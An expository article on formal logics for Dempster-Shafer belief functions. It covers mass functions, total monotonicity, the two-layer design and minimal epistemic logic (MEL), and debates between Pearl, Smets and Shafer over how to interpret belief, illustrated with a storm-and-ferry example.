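# Logics for Dempster-Shafer belief functions

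## Belief functions and what a logic for them must supply

A Dempster-Shafer belief function measures how far a body of evidence supports a proposition when the evidence is incomplete or only partly reliable. Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among individual possibilities, but a belief function can also assign weight to a set of possibilities, without dividing it among the members, when the evidence points to the set but favours none of them. The degree of belief in a proposition is the total weight on the sets whose members all make the proposition true. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, lists robotic perception, medicine, target tracking and auditing among the fields that use the theory, also called evidence theory.

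The mathematics of belief functions began in statistics. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, studied what happens to a probability measure when a mapping that sends each point to a set of points carries it from one space to another. The result is a system of lower and upper probabilities. Glenn Shafer developed this into a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that he had already renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" in his doctoral dissertation, to keep the word "probability" for objective chances. He took as axioms some inequalities that Dempster had noticed.

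Dempster and Shafer supplied rules for calculating with such degrees. In the mid-1980s, researchers began to ask whether people can also reason about them in a formal logic, with its own language, account of truth and proofs.

### Worlds, masses and beliefs

The theory starts from a question with exactly one correct answer and a finite set Ω of candidate answers, called the frame. For a logic, the natural candidates are truth assignments, which make each propositional variable (p, q and so on) either true or false. Each assignment is a possible world, and Ω is the set of all of them. A formula φ corresponds to the set Mod(φ) of worlds where φ is true. "And" corresponds to intersection, "or" to union and "not" to complement.

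Any set of worlds can also be translated into a formula if the number of variables is finite. Each world in the set is described by a conjunction that fixes the truth value of every variable, and the formula joins these conjunctions with "or". *An elementary belief function logic* (Dubois, Godo and Prade, 2023) relies on this translation. Because of it, a function on sets of worlds and a function on formulas carry the same information, provided that logically equivalent formulas get the same value.

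A small example will serve throughout. Let p be "the storm hit" and q "the ferry is cancelled". There are four worlds:

- w₁: the storm hit and the ferry is cancelled
- w₂: the storm hit and the ferry runs
- w₃: no storm, and the ferry is cancelled
- w₄: no storm, and the ferry runs

Mod(p) = {w₁, w₂} and Mod(q) = {w₁, w₃}. The conditional p→q ("if it hit, the ferry is cancelled") is false only in w₂, so Mod(p→q) = {w₁, w₃, w₄}. Four worlds have sixteen subsets, so there are sixteen propositions to have beliefs about, counting equivalent formulas as one.

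A mass function m gives each subset of Ω a non-negative weight. The weights sum to 1, and the empty set has weight 0. The subsets with positive weight are the focal sets. The weight m(E) measures the evidence that supports the claim that the true world is in E but supports no more specific claim.

Suppose that a coastal observer reports the storm, and that the chance that the observer is reliable is 0.8. If the observer is reliable, the true world is w₁ or w₂. If not, the report tells us nothing, and the true world could be any of the four. The mass function is therefore

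m({w₁, w₂}) = 0.8, m(Ω) = 0.2.

The remaining 0.2 goes to Ω rather than to "no storm", because the model treats an unreliable observer's report as uninformative, not as false. Now suppose a harbour clerk asserts p→q and is reliable with probability 0.7. Taken alone, the clerk's evidence gives m({w₁, w₃, w₄}) = 0.7 and m(Ω) = 0.3.

Chance here concerns the meaning of the evidence, and the event in question need not be random. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, retells an example by K. B. Laskey. A spy reports in code on whether the enemy will attack at dawn. The receiver knows only that the spy used one of two codes, with chances 1/3 and 2/3. The message is BANANA, which means "unable to determine" in the first code and "no attack" in the second. The receiver should therefore put mass 1/3 on the whole frame and 2/3 on {no attack}. This assignment requires no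 prior probability of an attack.

Two numbers summarise what a mass function implies about a proposition φ. Belief, Bel(φ), is the total mass of the focal sets that lie inside Mod(φ), so it measures the evidence that entails φ. Plausibility, Pl(φ), is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap Mod(φ), so it measures the evidence compatible with φ. A focal set fails to overlap Mod(φ) exactly when it lies inside Mod(¬φ), so Pl(φ) = 1 − Bel(¬φ). The values for the storm are as follows:

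| Proposition | Worlds | Bel, observer | Pl, observer | Bel, clerk | Pl, clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | w₁, w₂ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬p | w₃, w₄ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| q | w₁, w₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬q | w₂, w₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p→q | w₁, w₃, w₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| p∧¬q | w₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| p∨q | w₁, w₂, w₃ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither source alone gives any reason to believe or doubt that the ferry is cancelled. Deriving a belief in q from both sources together requires a further operation, Dempster's rule for combining independent evidence.

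With no evidence, the mass function is vacuous, meaning that all the mass is on Ω. Then every proposition that is not a tautology has belief 0, and every proposition that is not a contradiction has plausibility 1. Probability theory has no equally neutral state. The usual substitute is to give each possibility equal probability, but Denœux points out that the result then depends on how finely one describes the possibilities. If there are two, each gets 1/2. If one of them is then split into two variants, the other drops to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about it. The vacuous mass function avoids this problem because refining the frame leaves all the mass on the whole frame.

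### Total monotonicity

Since belief is a sum of masses, the beliefs in different propositions constrain each other. For two propositions the constraint is

Bel(φ∨ψ) ≥ Bel(φ) + Bel(ψ) − Bel(φ∧ψ),

and for three it is

Bel(φ∨ψ∨χ) ≥ Bel(φ) + Bel(ψ) + Bel(χ) − Bel(φ∧ψ) − Bel(φ∧χ) − Bel(ψ∧χ) + Bel(φ∧ψ∧χ).

There is one such inequality for each number of propositions. The right-hand side is the sum of the beliefs in the single propositions, minus the beliefs in the conjunctions of two, plus the beliefs in the conjunctions of three, and so on with alternating signs. Together, these inequalities are called total monotonicity.

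The inequality for two propositions holds because each focal set E contributes at least as much mass to the left-hand side as to the right. If E lies inside both Mod(φ) and Mod(ψ), the right-hand side adds its mass twice and subtracts it once. If E lies inside only one of them, the right-hand side adds its mass once. In both cases the left-hand side also counts the mass once. If E lies inside the union of the two but inside neither one, its mass appears only on the left. Ω is such a set in the observer's evidence. With φ = p and ψ = ¬p, the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 0.8 + 0 − 0, and the difference of 0.2 is the mass on Ω. The same argument works for more propositions, with more terms to count.

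A theorem from Shafer's book, which Denœux restates, gives the converse. Any function from the subsets of Ω to [0,1] that assigns 0 to the empty set and 1 to Ω, and that satisfies every one of these inequalities, is the belief function of some mass function. The mass function is also unique, and an explicit formula recovers it:

m(E) = Σ over subsets A of E of (−1)^|E∖A| Bel(A).

Here |E∖A| is the number of worlds in E but not in A, so a term is added when that number is even and subtracted when it is odd. For the observer's beliefs with E = Ω, the set Ω itself contributes 1. The two three-world sets that include both w₁ and w₂ contribute −0.8 each, the pair {w₁, w₂} contributes +0.8, and every other set contributes 0. The total is 1 − 1.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, as it should be.

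This equivalence is useful for a logic because its axioms can then refer only to degrees of belief, not to masses. However, the inequality for two propositions does not imply those for three or more. A counterexample has three possibilities, a, b and c, with belief 0 in each one alone, 1/2 in each pair and 1 in all three. The two-proposition inequality always holds here, but the three-proposition inequality fails for the three pairs because it would require 1 ≥ 3/2. The recovery formula would give the whole set a negative "mass" of 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. Dubois and colleagues therefore require the inequality at every order when they define belief functions directly on formulas. For probability, where equality replaces the inequality, the two-proposition case is enough.

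Belief functions are a special class of lower bounds on probability, because a cautious lower bound need not be totally monotone. Denœux gives a counterexample, taken from Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Heads has probability 1/2 on each toss. The lowest possible probability of two heads is 0 (the second toss always comes out opposite to the first), and the lowest possible probability of at least one head is 1/2 (the second toss always copies the first). These four lower bounds violate even the two-proposition inequality, which would require 1/2 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0. Every belief function does have a set of probability measures lying between Bel and Pl, obtained by sharing out each mass among the worlds of its focal set, but Denœux regards that set as a formal construction with no particular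 meaning in the theory.

### Two special cases

If every focal set contains a single world, the belief function is a probability measure. A world in the union of two sets must be in at least one of them, so any mass counted on the left of the inequality is also counted on the right, and equality holds. A single-world focal set that overlaps Mod(φ) must also lie inside Mod(φ), so Bel and Pl are equal.

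The other case is that of nested focal sets, E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Eᵣ. Those that lie inside Mod(φ) are then the first few in the chain, say E₁ to Eᵢ, and those that lie inside Mod(ψ) are E₁ to Eⱼ. The ones inside both run up to whichever of i and j is smaller. Adding up masses gives

N(φ∧ψ) = min(N(φ), N(ψ)),

where N, for necessity measure, is the customary letter for a belief function of this kind. The matching plausibility function is a possibility measure, and it takes the maximum over disjunctions. Possibilistic logic, an established formalism for graded certainty, rests on these measures.

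The observer's focal sets are nested, since {w₁, w₂} lies inside Ω, and so are the clerk's. Any source that makes one statement and is either reliable or uninformative produces a necessity measure. Under a necessity measure, a proposition with positive belief always has plausibility 1, as in the table above. This follows from the minimum rule, because φ∧¬φ has necessity 0, so at least one of φ and ¬φ must have necessity 0.

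Many belief functions belong to neither class. One example assigns mass 0.5 to Mod(p) = {w₁, w₂} and 0.5 to Mod(q) = {w₁, w₃}. These focal sets are not nested, and each contains more than one world. Bel(p) and Bel(q) are both 0.5. Neither focal set lies inside {w₁}, so Bel(p∧q) is 0, whereas the minimum rule would give 0.5.

### What makes a calculus a logic

The calculations so far use ordinary mathematics, and one can apply belief functions without a logic, but logicians want more than these calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* lists syntax, model-theoretic semantics, proof systems and completeness as topics to investigate for a logic. Classical propositional logic illustrates each of them.

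A logic's language is a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas. Its truth conditions determine whether each formula is true in each model, which here is a truth assignment. A formula is valid if it is true in all models, and premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model where all the premises are true. A proof system consists of axioms and rules, such as modus ponens, which allows the step from φ and φ→ψ to ψ. Anyone can check a proof line by line from the shape of the formulas, without considering models. The proof system is sound if everything provable is valid, and complete if everything valid is provable.

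In a logic for belief functions, the models should be mass functions on Ω, and the formulas should make claims about belief. A complete system must prove that p∨q is believed at least as strongly as p, since this holds under every mass function. The claim that p∧q is believed exactly as strongly as the less believed of p and q holds for the observer, the clerk and every necessity measure, but a sound system must not prove it, because it fails for the mass function split between Mod(p) and Mod(q). A complete system must also capture total monotonicity at every order, since the case of a, b and c shows that some functions satisfy the simplest inequality but come from no mass function.

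### Why a degree of belief cannot be a truth value

An obvious shortcut would be to use an existing logic with truth values between 0 and 1 and let Bel(φ) be the truth value of φ, so that "the storm hit" is true to degree 0.8. Such logics already have proof systems. The most important one for belief functions is Łukasiewicz logic, whose connectives add and subtract truth values within the limits of 0 and 1.

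The trouble is that these logics are truth-functional: the value of a compound formula depends only on the values of its parts. Belief does not work that way. Under total ignorance Bel(p) = 0 and Bel(¬p) = 0. If there were a function f that computed the value of a disjunction from the values of its two sides, then

f(0, 0) = Bel(p∨p) = Bel(p) = 0, and also f(0, 0) = Bel(p∨¬p) = 1.

No function can do both, and the argument does not require total ignorance. The observer has a good deal of evidence about the storm and none about the ferry, and the same conflict arises with q in place of p.

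The degrees of belief in the parts of a negation or conjunction do not determine the belief in the whole either. On the observer's evidence, ¬p and q both have belief 0, but the negation of ¬p has belief 0.8 and the negation of q has belief 0. For conjunction, we have seen a mass function with Bel(p) = Bel(q) = 0.5 and Bel(p∧q) = 0. Moving the masses to 0.5 on {w₁} and 0.5 on Ω leaves the beliefs in p and q unchanged but raises the belief in p∧q to 0.5.

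Probability is truth-functional only for negation, and necessity only for conjunction. The probability of ¬φ is always 1 minus the probability of φ, and the necessity of a conjunction is always the minimum of its conjuncts' necessities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* gives an example of how probability fails to be truth-functional for conjunction. The probability that the sun shines at noon tomorrow and it rains at midnight does not follow from the two separate probabilities, because the events may depend on each other. Belief functions in general, which include both classes, are not truth-functional for any connective.

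Dubois and Prade showed in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994) that a fully compositional treatment of uncertainty is impossible. They were replying to Charles Elkan, who had claimed to show that fuzzy logic is trivial. They argued that his result depends on too strong a notion of equivalence and concerns a fully compositional treatment of uncertainty. For example, let "and" be the minimum and "not" be 1 − x, as fuzzy logics often do, and require p∧¬p to have the value 0, as in classical logic. Then min(x, 1 − x) = 0, so x must be 0 or 1, which rules out all intermediate degrees. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001), they argued more broadly that a compositional account of belief at worst reduces to a plain assignment of true and false, and at best expresses very little.

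One could give up the requirement and let p∧¬p be somewhat true. This is reasonable for some statements. "The sea was rough" may be true to degree 0.6 even when we know the wave heights exactly, and then "the sea was not rough" is also somewhat true. Dubois and Prade accept truth-functional degrees for gradual statements like this one. But "the storm hit" in the example is either true or false, even if we don't know which. *On degrees of truth, partial ignorance and contradiction* extends the objection to logics that add "unknown" as a truth value. If p is unknown, then so is ¬p, and a truth-functional "or" must give p∨¬p and p∨p the same value, although anyone can be certain of p∨¬p without evidence.

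### Two layers

The solution is to separate the two kinds of value in the language itself. An inner layer contains ordinary formulas such as p, ¬q and p→q, which are true or false in each world and follow classical logic. The atoms of an outer layer are statements of the form "φ is believed", one for each inner formula φ, and this layer has its own connectives for combining them. As Dubois and colleagues describe it, φ stays Boolean, while the truth value of "φ is believed" is the degree of belief in φ, which can be any number in [0,1]. They write □φ for "φ is known or fully believed".

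This arrangement removes the paradox of the disjunction. On the observer's evidence, "q is believed" and "¬q is believed" both have truth value 0, while "q∨¬q is believed" has truth value 1. The last statement is an atom of the outer layer, not the disjunction of the other two, so no truth function has to compute its value from theirs. The outer disjunction "q is believed or ¬q is believed" correctly has value 0, since the observer supports neither. The outer connectives can be truth-functional because they apply only after the mass function has determined the values of the atoms, which is the step that is not truth-functional.

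The separation also gives two places to put a negation. If outer negation maps x to 1 − x, then on the observer's evidence "It is not the case that q is believed" has value 1 and "¬q is believed" has value 0. The language can therefore distinguish lacking a belief from believing the opposite. When degrees of belief are probabilities, the two values are always equal, so this distinction disappears.

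The outer layer can use graded truth, but it can also be two-valued, with atoms that are comparisons such as "the belief in p is at least 0.8". These are either true or false of a given mass function. The inner layer works the same way in both designs.

The outer layer treats "p is believed" and "p∨q is believed" as separate atoms, so its connectives alone do not constrain their values, and the first can exceed the second. The logic needs additional axioms to relate the atoms, and these must be strong enough to yield total monotonicity but weak enough to admit every mass function. How hard they are to find depends a good deal on how one interprets "φ is believed".

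## Belief as the probability that a proposition is known

Most logics for belief functions interpret "φ is believed" as "probably, φ is known". On the coastal observer's evidence, there is a probability of 0.8 that the storm is known to have hit and a probability of 0.2 that nothing is known. Whether something is known has a yes-or-no answer in each state of knowledge, so ordinary probability applies to it. In symbols,

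Bel(φ) = P(□φ),

where P is an ordinary probability and □φ ("φ is known") is true of a focal set E when E lies inside Mod(φ). Everything unusual about belief functions then comes from the box, while P obeys the familiar laws. To build a logic for belief functions, one can take a logic of □ and put a probability logic on top of it.

### Where the equation comes from

According to Dubois and colleagues, Enrique Ruspini seems to have been the first to connect belief functions with the logic of knowledge, in work from 1986 and 1987. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, 1986) enlarges possible worlds to describe both the facts and what an agent knows about them. In the storm example, one such world is "the storm hit, the ferry ran, and the agent knows only that the storm hit". Some events in this larger space concern only the agent's knowledge, and Ruspini showed that a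 probability on those events behaves exactly like belief and mass.

Such a probability also constrains the probability of the facts themselves. If knowledge is always correct, φ is true whenever it is known, and ¬φ is not known whenever φ is true. Therefore

Bel(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ Pl(φ).

Ruspini proved that these are the best possible bounds for a given state of knowledge. The observer's evidence allows P(p) to be anything from 0.8 to 1, depending on how often a storm hits when the observer is unreliable.

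Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives a similar interpretation in terms of proofs. He considers several logical theories, each with its own axioms and its own probability. The belief in φ is the total probability of the theories from which φ follows, which Pearl calls the "probability of provability". For the observer, a theory with the single axiom p has probability 0.8 and a theory with no special axioms has probability 0.2, so a proof of p exists with probability 0.8. By "proof" Pearl means logical consequence rather than derivation in a particular system, so each theory amounts to the set of worlds where its axioms are true, and these sets are the focal sets.

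Philippe Smets noticed in 1988 that belief has the form P(□φ), as Dubois and colleagues report. Smets (1993) then used this interpretation to study how beliefs should change, and obtained two rules from two kinds of revision. Suppose that we learn ψ. If we keep only the theories that already prove ψ, the belief in φ becomes Bel(φ∧ψ)/Bel(ψ), which is the geometrical rule. If we instead add ψ to every theory as a new axiom and discard any theory that becomes inconsistent, the result is Dempster's rule of conditioning:

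Bel(φ | ψ) = [Bel(ψ→φ) − Bel(¬ψ)] / [1 − Bel(¬ψ)].

The term Bel(ψ→φ) appears because adding ψ to a theory lets it prove φ exactly when the theory already proves ψ→φ. The harbour clerk's evidence gives p→q a belief of 0.7 and q a belief of 0. If we learn that the storm hit, Dempster's rule raises the belief in q to 0.7. The geometrical rule gives no answer because none of the clerk's theories proves p, which makes the denominator 0.

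David Harmanec, George Klir and Germano Resconi started from Kripke models, the standard models of modal logic, which is the branch of logic that deals with operators such as □. A Kripke model contains a set of worlds and an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that count as possible from there. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. Harmanec, Klir and Resconi take the belief in φ to be the proportion of worlds where □φ is true. For example, in a model with twenty worlds, p has a belief of 0.8 if □p is true at sixteen of them. Counting worlds can only produce fractions, but weighting the worlds unequally removes this restriction.

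### A minimal logic of knowledge

Belief functions do not need full Kripke models. *A simple modal logic for reasoning about revealed beliefs* (Banerjee and Dubois, 2009) proposed a much smaller logic, MEL (minimal epistemic logic). It has an atom □φ for each ordinary propositional formula φ, and its formulas are built from these atoms with "and", "or", "not" and "if". ◇φ stands for ¬□¬φ, "φ is not ruled out", so ◇φ∧◇¬φ means that the truth value of φ is unknown.

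A model of MEL is a non-empty set E of worlds, the ones that an agent considers possible. The truth conditions are short:

- □φ is true on E if E is contained in Mod(φ).
- ¬Φ is true on E if Φ is not.
- Φ∧Ψ is true on E if both Φ and Ψ are.

If the clerk is reliable, E is {w₁, w₃, w₄}, the set of worlds where p→q is true, so □(p→q) is true on E. But □q is false because the ferry runs in w₄, and □¬q is false because it is cancelled in w₁, so ◇q∧◇¬q is true.

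The proof system has the axioms of classical logic, applied to MEL formulas, together with three further groups:

- K: □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ)
- D: □φ → ◇φ
- Necessitation: □φ, whenever φ is a classical tautology

Modus ponens is the only inference rule. Axiom K means that knowledge is closed under known implications. Axiom D means that nobody knows both a proposition and its negation. It corresponds to the requirement that the empty set has no mass, because the empty set is contained in every Mod(φ), so an agent whose state was the empty set would know everything, including contradictions. Banerjee and Dubois (2014), in *A simple logic for reasoning about incomplete knowledge*, proved the system complete without using accessibility relations.

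Godo, Hájek and Esteva had earlier built a belief function logic on S5, the usual modal logic of knowledge. In S5 the accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into classes whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Dubois and colleagues give reasons for leaving several features of S5 out of MEL. S5 allows nested boxes, as in □□p ("it is known that p is known"). Its axioms can simplify these, but a belief function assigns them no value unless one introduces probabilities of probabilities. S5 also allows unboxed formulas, as in p∧¬□p ("the storm hit, but this is not known"). In a belief function every proposition occurs inside Bel, so a bare p has no counterpart. Since a MEL formula never refers to the actual world, a set E is enough to evaluate it, without a relation between worlds.

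MEL cannot express the S5 axiom □φ→φ, by which whatever is known is true, or Ruspini's inequality Bel(φ) ≤ P(φ), because each relates a boxed formula to an unboxed one. This may be an advantage for a logic of belief, since beliefs can be false, but reasoning about belief and truth together requires the richer language.

The box in MEL describes the knowledge of someone other than the speaker. Suppose a harbour master knows that the observer could see the whole coast, but has not heard the report. The harbour master can assert □p∨□¬p, "the observer knows whether the storm hit", without being able to assert either □p or □¬p. Dubois and colleagues point out that this would make no sense if the box referred to the speaker's own knowledge, since a speaker who knows whether the storm hit can say which is true. When the speaker is uncertain about what the other person knows, it is natural to assign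 probabilities to MEL formulas.

### The proof in both directions

A probability on MEL formulas is a function P with values in [0,1] that satisfies three conditions. Every theorem of MEL has probability 1, P(¬Φ) is 1 − P(Φ), and

P(Φ∨Ψ) = P(Φ) + P(Ψ) − P(Φ∧Ψ).

It follows that if Φ→Ψ is a theorem, then P(Φ) ≤ P(Ψ), and that equivalent formulas have equal probability. Dubois and colleagues prove that a function Bel on propositional formulas is a belief function if and only if some such P satisfies Bel(φ) = P(□φ) for every φ.

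For one direction, let Bel be a belief function. By Shafer's theorem it has a unique mass function m. Since m(∅) = 0, all the mass is on models of MEL, and we can treat m(E) as the probability that E is the agent's state of knowledge. Let P(Φ) be the total mass of the sets E on which Φ is true. P satisfies the three conditions because it is a sum of masses over models. The sets on which □φ is true are those contained in Mod(φ), and their total mass is Bel(φ) by definition.

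In the other direction, we start with P and define Bel(φ) as P(□φ). If φ is a tautology, necessitation makes □φ a theorem, so Bel(φ) = 1. D then gives Bel(¬φ) = 0, because □¬φ implies ¬□φ, and ¬□φ has probability 0. Equivalent formulas have equal belief, because K and necessitation make □φ and □ψ equivalent whenever φ and ψ are.

That leaves total monotonicity. Since φ→(φ∨ψ) is a tautology, □φ implies □(φ∨ψ), again by necessitation and K. The same holds for ψ, so

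□φ∨□ψ → □(φ∨ψ)

is a theorem. Hence Bel(φ∨ψ) ≥ P(□φ∨□ψ). The right-hand side is an ordinary probability of a disjunction, which we can expand:

P(□φ∨□ψ) = P(□φ) + P(□ψ) − P(□φ∧□ψ) = Bel(φ) + Bel(ψ) − Bel(φ∧ψ).

The last step holds because knowing two propositions is the same as knowing their conjunction. The result is the inequality for two propositions. The argument for n propositions is the same, but uses the inclusion-exclusion formula for n events. The infinitely many inequalities in Shafer's definition therefore follow from one simple theorem about knowledge and the additivity of probability.

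The converse, □(φ∨ψ) → □φ∨□ψ, is not a theorem. When the observer is unreliable, E is Ω, and p∨¬p is known although neither p nor ¬p is. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the probability that the disjunction is known but neither disjunct is.

Adding the converse as an axiom would rule out every E with more than one world. If φ is true in one world of E and false in another, then φ∨¬φ is known on E, but neither φ nor ¬φ is. Only single-world models would remain, and these are the special case of probability. In this sense, probability theory describes an agent who certainly knows everything about the world, although we are uncertain what the agent knows.

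### A formula for each focal set

The belief in a proposition adds up the masses of many focal sets, but MEL can also single out one of them. For each world w, let σ_w be the conjunction that is true only in w, and let φ_E be a formula that is true exactly in the worlds of E. Dubois and colleagues define

Σ_E = □φ_E ∧ ⋀_{w∈E} ¬□(φ_E∧¬σ_w).

The first part is true on a set S if S is contained in E. Each remaining part takes one world w of E and requires that S not be contained in E \ {w}. S must therefore contain every world of E and no others, so E is the only model of Σ_E. The formula means that φ_E is all that is known.

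For the observer's focal set {w₁, w₂}, Σ_E simplifies to □p∧◇(p∧q)∧◇(p∧¬q), which means that the observer knows the storm hit and both possibilities for the ferry remain open. The formula □p alone is not enough to identify this set, because it is also true on {w₁} and on {w₂}.

Since Σ_E is true on E and nowhere else, P(Σ_E) = m(E). The logic can therefore express mass, as the probability that E describes exactly what is known. Different sets E yield incompatible formulas Σ_E, and every MEL formula is equivalent to the disjunction of the Σ_E for its models. Two propositional variables give fifteen possible models and therefore 2¹⁵ = 32,768 MEL formulas up to equivalence, compared with sixteen formulas in the inner layer. The sixteen beliefs Bel(φ) still determine P on all the MEL formulas, because they determine the fifteen masses.

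### Belief as an inner measure

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern arrived at belief functions without a box operator in *Uncertainty, Belief, and Probability* (1991). A probability need not be defined for every set of outcomes, and the sets for which it is defined are called measurable. The inner measure of any other set is the probability of the largest measurable set inside it, and its outer measure is the probability of the smallest measurable set containing it. These largest and smallest sets always exist when there are finitely many outcomes.

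Their example concerns the probability that a man called Ron wears a single-breasted suit. Ron has two blue suits, both single-breasted, and two grey suits, one single-breasted and one double-breasted. He tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, then takes the rightmost suit of that colour from the rack. His wife sometimes rearranges the rack according to fashion, in a way we know nothing about.

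"Blue" and "grey" each have probability 1/2, but nothing determines how to divide the probability of "grey" between the two grey suits. "Single-breasted" is therefore not measurable. The largest measurable event it contains is "blue", so its inner measure is 1/2. The smallest measurable event containing it is the whole set of four suits, so its outer measure is 1. These values are also the belief and plausibility of "single-breasted" under the mass function that gives 1/2 to the set of blue suits and 1/2 to the set of grey suits.

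By the same reasoning, every inner measure on a finite set is a belief function whose focal sets are the smallest measurable sets with positive probability. These sets never overlap, but the observer's focal sets {w₁, w₂} and Ω do. Since a belief function determines its mass function uniquely, no choice of measurable sets in Ω yields the observer's beliefs as an inner measure.

We can solve this problem by replacing each world with copies, one for each focal set that contains it. In the observer example, this gives six states: w₁ and w₂ with the observer reliable, and all four worlds with the observer unreliable. These two groups are disjoint, so we can make them measurable, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The storm hit in four of the six states, and the largest measurable event within those four is the reliable group. The inner measure of "the storm hit" is therefore 0.8, which matches the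 belief function. Fagin and Halpern's result is therefore that belief functions and inner measures coincide as functions on formulas, though not as functions on the subsets of a fixed set.

The enlarged space is also an S5 model if we treat two states as indistinguishable when they belong to the same group. Then □φ is true exactly at the states whose whole group lies inside φ. The largest measurable event inside φ is therefore the event that φ is known, and its probability is P(□φ). The main difference between the two approaches is that a logic of inner measures needs no symbol for knowledge but must allow events that have no probability of their own.

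### Provable or true?

Pearl regarded his interpretation as the key to understanding belief functions, and wrote to other researchers that it had settled all his difficulties with them (Pearl 1999). He also used it to argue that belief functions often measure the wrong thing. An engineer testing a circuit, for example, wants the probability that a component is faulty, but a belief function gives the probability that the evidence leaves no other explanation. Replacing parts based only on the second probability could be a bad policy.

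Pearl did find cases where the question is about necessity. Someone who plans a construction project may ask how likely it is that a shortage of resources will force a change of design. But if the estimates in a plan contradict each other, the schedule is impossible. This can happen, so it would be wrong to discard contradictory theories as Dempster's rule does. The only example he found that fits the whole calculation is about a finished project, where someone asks in hindsight how likely it is that some decision had been unavoidable.

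In *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) defended the calculus as a form of probabilistic reasoning with intervals. According to Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, they held that probabilities of provability are the best information an analyst has. Pearl disagreed because analysts often know that two events are independent, or that one is more probable than another, and belief functions express this poorly.

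If-then rules cause a related difficulty. Suppose a second clerk, independent of the first and reliable with probability 0.9, asserts that the ferry is cancelled if the storm did not hit. With Pearl's numbers, one rule has strength 0.7, the other has strength 0.9, and one of their conditions must hold. Since q is provable only if both clerks are reliable, the belief in q is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, but Pearl argues that it should be at least 0.7. Dividing the cases more finely lowers the belief further. In another of his examples, five rules with strengths between 0.2 and 0.999 cover all the cases and produce a belief of 0.0575.

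How serious this is depends on what the 0.7 means. If it is the chance that the clerk's statement is reliable, then 0.63 is the correct probability that the evidence guarantees a cancellation. If it means 70% of storms lead to cancellations, then it is a conditional probability, and putting mass 0.7 on Mod(p→q) misrepresents it. The storm example uses the first meaning, but Pearl complains that builders of expert systems routinely used the same encoding for the second.

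Pearl's best-known objection is the "spoiled sandwich" effect, in which an unconditional belief falls below both of the conditional beliefs it ought to lie between. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin, guessing ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul reasons that he has an even chance of winning whichever sandwich it is. In the provability calculation, however, neither heads nor tails alone proves that Paul wins, so his belief in winning is 0. If he learns that the sandwich is ham, heads proves a win, and if he learns that it is turkey, tails does, so either way his belief rises to 1/2. An agent who acted on such beliefs would pay to be told the filling, although the answer could make no difference to any choice.

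In MEL terms, the agent always knows exactly one of the conditionals "if ham, Paul wins" and "if turkey, Paul wins", but a proof by cases requires both. The result is right if the question is whether a win is assured, but wrong as a measure of how much to bet on winning.

Smets disputed the principle itself. In an example of his that Pearl retells, each of three potential killers independently chooses a gun with probability 0.2, and we don't know how the killer will be selected from among them. Smets defends a belief of 0.2³ = 0.008 that the killer will use a gun, since a gun is guaranteed only if all three have chosen one. Pearl answers 0.2, because that is the probability for each of the three. The lower number makes sense if someone who prefers knives might select the killer after seeing the weapons. Pearl asked whether it could still be right when we are certain that the selection comes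 first, and whether belief functions can express that certainty.

More fundamentally, Smets rejected the idea that degrees of belief must be betting rates. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets 2000) separates a "credal" level, where people hold beliefs, from a "pignistic" level, where they convert these into a probability to make decisions. Suppose that a witness with reliability 0.7 says that a killer is male, and that men and women were equally suspect beforehand. A Bayesian calculation yields 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Smets puts the belief at 0.7, because the other 0.15 would be justified only if a random process had picked the killer from a half-male population. For Paul's bet, the pignistic conversion divides each mass equally among the worlds of its focal set, which restores the sensible value of 1/2. But Pearl replied that this conversion does not guarantee sensible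 choices in general, and that it is unclear what use the detail in a belief function is if it must be converted to a probability anyway.

Smets describes his transferable belief model as "a theory in itself, not an adaptation of probability theory", and he lists the probability of modal propositions as only one of several interpretations of belief functions. A logic can still use Bel(φ) = P(□φ), because the theorem holds for every belief function, whatever the masses measure. Someone who shares Smets's view can treat P as a mathematical device.

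Glenn Shafer had a different worry, which came up in the debate about the three prisoners. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will be released, and the guard names Carl. Dempster's rule discards the case where Carl is the victim and raises Art's belief in his own execution to 1/2. It would do the same if the guard had named Bob, so Art's belief seems bound to rise whatever he hears. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer notes that the puzzle began as one about probability. Strictly, one may condition on new information only if the model includes a protocol, which specifies what one might be told and under which conditions. If the guard chooses at random when Art is the victim, the Bayesian answer stays at 1/3, but Art may have no evidence about how the guard chooses.

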